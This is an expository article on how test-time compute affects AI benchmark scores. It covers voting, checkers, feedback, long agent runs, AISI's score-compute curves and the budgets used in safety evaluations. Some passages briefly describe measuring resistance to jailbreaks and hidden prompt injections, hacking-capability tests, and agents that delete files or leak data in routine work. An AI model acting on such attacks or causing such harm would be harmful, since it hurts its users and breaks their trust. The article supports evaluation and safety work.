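Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. On 128 competition problems, they confirmed that failure on each one falls exponentially with k, as the formula requires. The average can still fall much more slowly, as a power law k^(−b), if enough tasks have success rates close to zero, specifically if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). If success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, b = 1 and the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. With more very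 hard tasks, b is smaller. At b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failures, so successive tenfold increases cut the unsolved share of a benchmark from 60% to 30%, then 15%, then 7.5%. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had earlier derived a power law from a simple model of memorisation.

### Voting

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct, but someone who needs an answer has to choose one. The simplest way is to submit the most frequent answer. This is called self-consistency or majority voting, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), like other papers, proves that the most probable answer wins as the number of votes grows, because by the law of large numbers each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. If the most probable answer is wrong, more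 votes make the method more likely to choose it.

If a model gets each of two questions right 40% of the time, its pass@k is the same on both, but voting can help on one and hurt on the other. On the first question, the wrong samples are spread evenly over six answers, with 10% each. The right answer leads by 30 points, so a vote among 99 samples is almost sure to pick it. On the second, the wrong samples all give the same answer, so a vote is right only 27% of the time with nine samples and about 2% of the time with 99.

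A log that records only whether each sample was right can't show how a vote would have gone, because the result also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of a pool of 20 responses, eight of them correct. A vote among nine responses drawn from that pool is right 20.5% of the time if the wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

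According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of votes needed scales as one over the square of the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer. A lead of one percentage point therefore takes about a hundred times as many votes as a lead of ten.

On real benchmarks, adding more samples to a vote raises the score at first and then stops helping. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% after about 64 samples and then barely moved, while pass@k climbed to 88%. The model was right in most of its attempts on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems the model usually got wrong, where the right answer still got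 the most votes because the wrong answers were scattered.

Voting can also lower accuracy on some questions even when it raises the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that for small models, a vote among 64 samples did worse than a single attempt on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither the level of agreement among samples nor the model's uncertainty over individual tokens could identify those problems in advance.

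Voting may add less to reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept model weights fixed and switched reasoning on and off, collecting 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the outcome. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence didn't reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

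Voting also needs answers that a program can count, so it doesn't work for essays. It works badly when a question has several right answers, because the votes split among them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) used 126 problems about cause-and-effect diagrams, many with more than one valid solution. It found that for trained models, voting stopped improving after 16 samples, while a program that checked each answer kept finding more correct ones.

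### Choosing with a checker

With a perfect checker, the score is pass@k. Some fields have nearly perfect checkers. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, and a test suite can reject most faulty programs. But Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In their programming contest set, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

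A checker's small error rate matters a great deal when correct answers are rare. In the earlier task with p = 0.02, a checker that accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones will accept about two correct answers and five wrong ones from 100 samples. Choosing at random among them gives the right answer 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29% of the time, although pass@100 is 87%. The result would still be 29% with a thousand samples, because the accepted correct and wrong answers would increase in the same proportion.

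When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 on competition mathematics, pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried three ways of choosing a final answer from the samples: voting, a model trained to score answers, and a combination of the two. Over the same range of samples, the most any method improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

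Newer checkers do better, particularly if they are stronger than the model they check. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) sampled small open models four times per problem on three mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Change from a majority vote, in points | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice among the four samples | +6 | +12 | +18 |
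| Stronger model as checker | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Model checks its own samples | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The last two rows used the same prompt and decision rule. Models checking their own work approved it far too readily. The stronger checker gained another 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points when it could reason freely instead of filling in a fixed form. It had helped to select some of the problems, which might have inflated its score, but it also beat the vote on the others.

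Agrawal and colleagues also give a rule for when a checker should overturn a vote. The checker's approval rate for right answers, divided by its approval rate for wrong ones, must exceed the ratio of the leading answer's odds of being right to its rival's. Suppose an answer with three votes out of four is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), and an answer with one vote is right 10% of the time (1 to 9). The ratio of these odds is 36. The checker in the earlier example approves right answers only 20 times as often as wrong ones, so letting it overturn this vote would do more harm than good.

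A strong checker may work out the answer itself instead of only selecting among the candidate answers, in which case the gain comes from adding a better model to the system. A score with an outside checker therefore depends on the weights of both models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, proposes controls to separate selection from solving, and found that some of the gain from checkers did come from selection.

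Some tasks have no easy check. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives open-ended writing and ambiguous advice as examples, and expects extra inference to help most where answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Agents' work can be hard to judge even when it is technical. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined 36 command-line tasks, each with five recorded runs, some successful and some failed. A language model's scores for the runs barely separated them, with a median gap of 0.049.

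### Trying again after feedback

A model can be shown what was wrong with its last answer before it tries again, instead of starting afresh each time. If attempt i succeeds with probability p_i after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within k rounds is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k). This chance is higher than with independent sampling if the feedback raises the later probabilities, and lower if the model keeps repeating its first idea.

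Balachandran and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-4o and o1. They gave GPT-4o up to 256 independent attempts, and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. They also tested it with up to 32 rounds of feedback, in which the same model saw the solution and criticised its own wrong answers without revealing the solution.

With more calls, GPT-4o's score rose from 42% to 95% on easy travelling salesman problems, nearly matching o1, but it gained little on hard ones. On the AIME, its score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of calls. Independent attempts worked better than feedback for GPT-4o on the AIME, while feedback was more efficient on the easy travelling salesman problems, perhaps because GPT-4o is worse at finding flaws in mathematics. o1 gained more from feedback than from independent attempts.

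Both methods relied on the answer key, so the scores are upper limits on what a user could get. Even telling a model only that its answer is wrong can reveal a lot, because ruling out three options on a four-option question leaves only the correct one.

### Long agent runs

An agent works over many turns, calling tools and reading the results, and its harness normally feeds the whole history back to the model each turn. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about five million tokens, unless the provider stores and reuses earlier computation. The history eventually fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Many harnesses therefore have the agent summarise its progress and continue from the summary. This lets a run go on much longer, but the agent may lose details that the summary leaves out.

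*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and ran several of them at increasing lengths. When an agent tried to stop early, the harness prompted it to continue. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and some fluctuated from the start. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B improved reliably as its history grew from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens, but not from 112,000 to 128,000. Agents sometimes lost correct answers they had reached in shorter runs.

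Summarising the history before each turn didn't remove the plateau in the two models tested. Feedback from GPT-5 raised scores, especially in coding, but they still levelled off. But forcing an agent to continue when it would otherwise stop is a harsh test, and the limit has since risen. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, newer models still benefited from budgets of tens of millions of tokens.

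Li and colleagues also ran the agents several times on each task. Going from one run to four raised pass@k by about half on average, but the agents often failed to pick the successful run. GPT-5 generally judged the runs less accurately than the agents themselves did, the opposite of what Agrawal and colleagues found in mathematics. This may be partly because the study measured self-judgement only on successful runs, so a judge that approved everything would have scored perfectly.

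### One model, several scores

The small Llama model in Bay and Yearick's analysis scored 27% on a single attempt, 45% with a vote across attempts and 88% at pass@256, all on the same problems with the same weights.

The single-attempt score reflects the performance a user gets from one call. Developers often average it over many runs, which makes it more precise without raising it. A long chain of thought or a long agent run still counts as one attempt, so this score should also be reported with its token budget.

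A user can reproduce a vote over k sampled answers without the answer key, at k times the price of a single answer. The score levels off as k grows, so a vote over 1,000 answers may score hardly better than one over 64, and the extra cost is no sign of extra ability. Nor does a plateau mean that further sampling would produce no more correct answers.

Pass@k is the score a system would get if it always picked the best of its k attempts. That is a fair measure when the system comes with a reliable checker, such as one that writes formal proofs. It is less fair for SWE-bench Lite, because the tests that decided the 56% came with the benchmark, and a programmer with a new bug doesn't have them. Pass@k can be almost meaningless on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options would score 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%, with five attempts. GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from 48% to 74% when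 Balachandran and colleagues counted the best of five attempts, which is close to the best reasoning model's single-attempt score of 78% but slightly below the score for guessing.

Scores that involve a checker or feedback should also be reported with which model did the checking and whether it had information that a user would lack. The budget should include the checker's tokens. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, checking added between 44% and 100% to the cost of sampling.

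Comparing one model's single-attempt score with another's score over several attempts can reverse their ranking. With one attempt per bug on SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o fixed 24% of the bugs and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9%. With the same weights but five attempts per bug, DeepSeek produced at least one working fix for 29.6%, for less than a third of what GPT-4o's single attempts cost. That made DeepSeek the better buy for anyone who could recognise a working fix.

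## Measuring the score at many budgets

Evaluators can show how much a score depends on test-time compute by plotting one against the other. They can run the model once with a large token budget, record how many tokens it had used when it solved each task, and calculate its score at smaller budgets without running it again. A run that succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a success at a budget of 5 million and a failure at 1 million.

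McFadyen and colleagues used this method in their June 2026 study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). If run i earns a final score s_i and first reaches it after κ_i tokens, its contribution at budget t is

S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise.

The score-compute curve is the average score of all N runs at each token budget t, (1/N) Σ S_i(t). Suppose a model attempts a task five times and succeeds in three runs, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens. The curve rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 6 million.

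A curve built this way can never fall, because a run counts as solved once it has produced a right answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The curve therefore can't show the harm that long reasoning sometimes does. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission of each run, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

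### Tokens, dollars or minutes

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, but evaluators have to decide which tokens to include. An agent rereads its history on every turn, so an evaluator who counted only its output could record a fiftieth of the tokens a long run actually used. McFadyen and colleagues counted everything the model read and wrote. A token also takes more computation in a large model than in a small one.

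Measuring in dollars partly corrects for that, since bigger models usually cost more per token, and it shows what a customer or an attacker would have to pay. But prices can change when the model doesn't, as the revised costs for o3 showed. A huge token count can also look modest in dollars. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on tests with the security company Irregular, put the average cost of a hacking run capped at 50 million tokens at about $10, and the maximum below $60. Even a run that reached the cap therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the $60 that ARC Prize first assumed for o3. This is partly because providers charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

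Time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it depends on the hardware and on how many attempts run in parallel, as they did in the large o3 test. In TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, so a model on faster servers can use more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate from their own runs that these limits amount to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens.

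Some developers count actions instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model beat a human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzle benchmark. Action efficiency is a reasonable measure of how well the model explores, but it reveals little about compute, because a model can think for any length of time between actions.

### Twelve models and seven benchmarks

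McFadyen and colleagues tested six models in their main experiment: three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They added earlier AISI results from two hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five, which brought the total to 12 models. Every model attempted each task five times under each condition.

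The harness was deliberately simple and nearly the same throughout. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised it and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the harness ended the run if three or more answers in a row were equivalent. The main experiment covered 398 tasks under two feedback conditions and came to almost 24,000 runs.

The table compares scores at the study's caps with scores at the budgets that evaluators usually allow. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, from the usual budget to the cap.

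| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
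| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its cap was only 37% above the usual budget. It gained more per tenfold increase in budget than Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects, although an estimate from such a small range is very rough. AISI also found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that rise falls within the budgets that evaluators already use. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stayed flat over a 625-fold increase in budget.

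The ranges after the ± signs appear to show how much the gain varied among the six models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the ranges are nearly as large as the gains, so some models probably gained far more than 12 points and others very little. The researchers also had only the 12 public FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points there is less than one and a half problems. The newer models may have seen some of those problems in training.

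The two hacking tests had the largest token caps. One has 71 short challenges in which the model must find a hidden string, and all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. In the March tests, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

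*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study of seven models on that network and a simulated industrial control system, found no plateau. In the later data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the oldest and newest of the five models, levelled off on The Last Ones before reaching 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

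### Deciding where to stop

Because a curve that is still rising gives only a lower bound, McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the end of each one. With y(t) as the score at budget t, they computed

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which converts the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase. They treated a curve as having levelled off if g was below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

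With so few runs, one or two successes can decide whether a curve passes the threshold. Each curve for Humanity's Last Exam or SWE-Bench Pro rests on 500 runs, so one run is worth 0.2 points. A single success in the second half of the budget leaves the curve below the threshold, and two push it above. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one success is enough. The verdicts are clearest on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and on TerminalBench, where all six were still improving at 10 million.

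Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% of those on FrontierMath stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, about a third, used up the budget. So the curves often flattened because the models had stopped producing new answers, and a harness that pushed them towards different approaches might have moved the plateau.

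Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at tiny budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget where cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending.

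The budget that needs the fewest tokens per success can be far too small to show what a model can do. In AISI's example, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, each success would take 40 million tokens with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. If the score followed a straight line between those points on a logarithmic token axis, the number of tokens per success would be lowest at a budget of about 3 million, where the model solves only 8% of tasks. Those successes take fewer tokens because they come from the easier tasks. Tokens per success is a useful measure for judging whether an attack would be profitable, but a safety evaluator who tested only up to that budget would miss most of what this model can do.

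### Telling the model whether it was right

The two conditions in the main experiment differed in the message the model received after submitting an answer. In one, the message only confirmed that the harness had saved the answer. In the other, the message showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the run.

The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. When they could keep submitting without feedback, about 33% of runs included a right answer, and with feedback about 50% did. The weights and the questions were the same, so the last 17 points came from information in the answer key. A model tends to settle on an answer and repeat it unless it learns that the answer was wrong. With feedback, scores kept improving for about 13 submissions. The researchers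 had removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could have worked through the options.

The curve with feedback therefore measures how often a model can find an answer when someone who already knows it marks every attempt. Such feedback is realistic for work with a built-in check, such as programming, formal proof or hacking, but someone with an unsolved question about history or medicine has nobody to mark the attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

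Even the curve without feedback overstates what a user would get, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is right. A user would have to know which submission to keep.

Allowing many submissions also gives the marker more chances to accept a wrong answer. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, so McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample of its decisions with two stronger models. GPT-4o-mini had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 right ones. So lenient marking can't explain the gains. If anything, the feedback sometimes steered a model away from a correct answer.

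### One long run or ten short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one run of that length or ten runs of a million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's cap, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
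| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Fresh starts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, the model works with tools and builds on its earlier work, so a short run may end before it makes useful progress. The newer models generally gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, three of the six (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

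So two laboratories could use the same number of tokens on the same model and publish scores 19 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam. The higher score would again depend on somebody being able to recognise the successful run.

### When curves cross

Suppose an old model scores 30% with 100,000 tokens per task and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. A new model scores 20% with the same budget but gains 15 points each time.

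| Tokens per task | Old model | New model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| 1 million | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 10 million | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| 100 million | 45% | 65% | +20 |

An evaluator who tested only at 100,000 tokens would conclude that the new model was worse. One who tested only at 1 million would conclude that a year of work had achieved nothing, and one who tested only at 100 million would find the new model far ahead. All three would have measured the scores correctly. If the models start at a₁ and a₂ points and gain b₁ and b₂ points per tenfold increase in the token budget, their scores are equal after (a₁ − a₂)/(b₂ − b₁) tenfold increases, which here is one.

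Published rankings can suffer from this, but an understated lead seems to be the more common problem. The six models form 15 pairs, and on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the correlations McFadyen and colleagues report imply that the newer model scored higher at the cap in 14 of them. In 10 or 11 of the 15, the newer model also needed fewer tokens to pass 5%. In most pairs, therefore, the newer model was ahead early on and its lead then grew.

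In some of the remaining pairs, the curves must cross, because the older model passed 5% first but the newer one finished ahead. This happened in at least three pairs on TerminalBench and four on FrontierMath, though some of these crossings may be due to chance or occur at budgets too small to matter. Reversals are quite common on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

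### Noam Brown and the Deep Think release

The choice of budget became a safety dispute in February 2026, when Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on each question. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. Google published no safety results with the update.

*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, records that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked whether he had missed the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. Calvin wrote that not writing one after such a jump "seems nuts", and that it was a bad incentive if companies that disclosed nothing escaped the scrutiny others received. After correcting its first statement, Google said that its safety framework didn't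 require a new assessment, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them soon.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had overlooked the main issue. He argued that if intelligence depends on inference compute, anyone willing to build a harness that used even more of it could already far outperform Deep Think. Laboratories had written most of their safety frameworks in about 2023, before test-time compute made much difference. By 2026, the gap between GPT-5.2's scores at its low and extra-high settings was very large on the hardest tests.

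Brown proposed making the inference budget part of the measurement. For example, an evaluator would test how well a model could do with $1,000 of inference and a really good harness. He thought that if Google had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety, apart from giving casual users an easier way to get a good harness. He returned to the proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, where he argued for plotting performance against compute and for safety frameworks that account for "realistic high-compute use".

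A risk threshold of this kind needs both a level of performance and a budget. A developer would ask how often a model can break into a well-defended network for $1,000, rather than whether it can do so at all. If tokens became cheap enough, a model could then cross the threshold without any change in its weights.

Mowshowitz accepted part of this. If Google's harness was no better than what users could already build, Google should have tested the original model with a similar harness. If it was better, it needed its own tests. But Mowshowitz thought Brown underrated the difficulty of spending money well. Much of that difficulty is in working out how to use $1,000 of inference on one question, so a company that sells a ready-made way to do it for $1,000 gives a malicious user something new. He admitted that this argument relied on "security through obscurity", and thought that much of the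 existing case for safety did too.

Both men had assumed that Deep Think was the old model with more computation, and that turned out to be false. A week later Google released a new model, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* called it the upgraded "core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. The scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card, allow a rough division:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think |
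|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

On ARC-AGI-2, the new model at its ordinary high setting gained 46 of the 53.5 points, and Deep Think added the other 7.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, the new model gained 6.9 points and Deep Think added 4. The new model may have used more tokens than the old one at a setting of the same name, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new weights. Still, a thorough test of Gemini 3 Pro at $1,000 per question would not have covered what Google released, so Calvin was right to ask for a new assessment in this case. Brown's proposal doesn't depend on his reading of the case. If Google had published a score-compute curve for each model, readers could have seen how much of the gain came from extra compute instead of guessing.

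### What developers report about budgets

Most developers don't publish enough to draw such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 papers, system cards, announcements and leaderboards that reported or described tests on their benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no limit on cost. Google's model card, for example, compares Gemini at "High", Claude at "Max" and GPT at "xhigh". These are each company's own names for its settings, and they have no common unit.

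Google DeepMind applied something like Brown's test to hacking. It ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, and the model did considerably worse with Deep Think once inference costs were taken into account. Even at "high levels of inference", Deep Think showed no sign of greater hacking ability. The model card gives no token counts or dollar amounts for either mode, so readers can't tell how high those levels were. The result is a warning against assuming that more inference always makes a model more dangerous. It doesn't contradict AISI's rising curves, because longer thinking and a longer agent run are different ways to use tokens.

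For the other dangers it assessed, such as help with biological weapons, Google tested the model in Deep Think mode, which makes sense if the aim is to find the most a model can do. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on GPT-5 Pro, which was GPT-5 with parallel test-time compute, because it regarded the ordinary model's results as strong proxies. That might be nearly true on tasks like those in TerminalBench, where ten runs added six points, but it would be a poor assumption wherever parallel attempts add 19 points.

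OpenAI's general policy is to treat any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision. But a lower bound is hard to use without knowing the compute budget behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates that model "Critical", the framework's top level, for cybersecurity. In explaining the rating, OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step, but doesn't say how much computation this takes.

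The same system card does use a budget when it measures how well Astra resists attack. To test it against jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model give harmful help), OpenAI let automated attackers make n attempts and counted the defence as successful only if every attempt failed. If attacks are independent and a model resists each with probability r, it resists all n with probability rⁿ. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other content, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Over 100 independent attacks, that would raise the chance of resisting them all from 2% to 81%. Real attacks are not independent, and a persistent attacker learns from failures, so OpenAI directly measured how resistance to jailbreaks changes with n.

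### The attacker's budget and the ordinary user's

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting both ends of the curve. The high end shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and the low end shows what people with little money could. But a safety threshold still has to specify a budget, because the same model can be above the threshold at one end and below it at the other.

There is a strong argument for testing hacking ability with a large budget. An attacker may need only one success, which could be worth far more than the tokens, and gets the same sort of feedback that raised scores in AISI's study. Attackers other than governments can also afford a $60 run. Cost is a weak reason for developers to skip such tests, since five runs at each of AISI's 71 short challenges would cost about $3,600 per model at $10 a run.

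An unlimited test-time compute budget would make the test useless for decisions, because nearly every model would cross the threshold. With enough attempts and a perfect checker, even the tiny Pythia-160M could solve most competition mathematics problems. Large budgets are also less realistic where checking is slow. For example, someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen can't quickly test a thousand suggested protocols.

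Ordinary settings matter for a different class of harm, the kind that happens during routine work. An agent that deletes files or leaks data does so at whatever budget its users normally use, and a small failure rate adds up over millions of runs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment". That standard fits this kind of risk well, but it fits theft less well because someone who stole the weights could run them at any setting.

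A workable compromise is to match the budget to the attacker one is worried about and add a margin for falling token prices. That margin can be large. In AISI's example of a model that goes from 5% to 30%, the score rises by about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If tokens became five times cheaper, the same money would add another 12 or 13 points with unchanged weights. Google leaves a safety buffer by using an "alert threshold". If a model stays below it, Google takes this as a sign that models developed before the next round of tests will be safe too. A buffer that allows only for better models would be too small if tokens also became five times cheaper between rounds.

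Researchers have not settled how large the budget must be before a low score is reassuring. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve new tasks. It is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. On its hacking challenges, the latest models' scores were still rising beyond 100 million tokens per task.

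## Dividing a gain between the model and the spending

Even with scores measured at several budgets, analysts can disagree about how much of a gain comes from better weights and how much from a bigger budget. In 2025, two analyses of the same pair of Claude models, based on the same test data, reached different answers. Epoch AI split the gain about evenly between training and extra tokens. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, attributed between 63% and 92% of it to the extra tokens, depending on the benchmark.

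### Reading the new model's line at the old budget

The newer model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and the older was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users can choose how long 3.7 Sonnet thinks, so Epoch AI had scores for it at several output token counts, t. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the scores lay close to a straight line, f(t) = a + b log₁₀ t.

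Ord read this line at t_old, the number of tokens that 3.5 Sonnet had used. That gives an estimate of what 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote no more than its predecessor. If S_old is the older model's score and t_new is the newer model's largest token count, then

training gain = f(t_old) − S_old

spending gain = f(t_new) − f(t_old)

and the two add up to the whole improvement. Ord did this for three benchmarks: MATH level 5 (school competition problems), GPQA Diamond (science questions) and a mock AIME.

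| Benchmark | Training gain, in points | Spending gain, in points | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought were up to 30 times as long as the older model's. A 28-point gain over a 30-fold increase is 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the number of tokens would add about 6 points, the same as the gain from training.

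The straight line is the weakest part of the method, because the true curve must flatten near 0% and 100%. Ord thought this partly explained the extreme result on the mock AIME. When he fitted S-shaped curves instead, the training gain was still much smaller than the spending gain.

### The same gain in training compute

Epoch AI measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old model's training compute would have to be multiplied to match the new model's score. Its researchers Anson Ho and Arden Berg plotted the scores of a family of conventional models against their pretraining compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute used to train the old model. For o1 against GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9. For the two Sonnets, the estimates ranged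 from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

3.7 Sonnet can run with its thinking turned off, so Ho and Berg could divide the gain into two steps. They attributed the step from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without thinking to training, and the further step to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to more test-time compute. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means that each step contributed a factor of about 3.2.

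Even with thinking turned off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg's method attributes any gain from the extra tokens to training. They mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, whereas Ord's method corrects for it. At 19 points per tenfold increase, the extra tokens would add 6 to 9 points on MATH level 5. Moving those points from spending to training would raise training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which accounts for most of the disagreement on that benchmark.

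The split also depends on whether improvement is measured in points or in training compute. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, a gain of a few points can take a lot of extra training. Ord's 4-point training gain is 8% of the improvement in points. If 3.5 Sonnet had scored 5% on the mock AIME (an invented figure) and scores followed a logistic curve, the same gain would be 20% of the improvement measured in tenfold increases in training compute.

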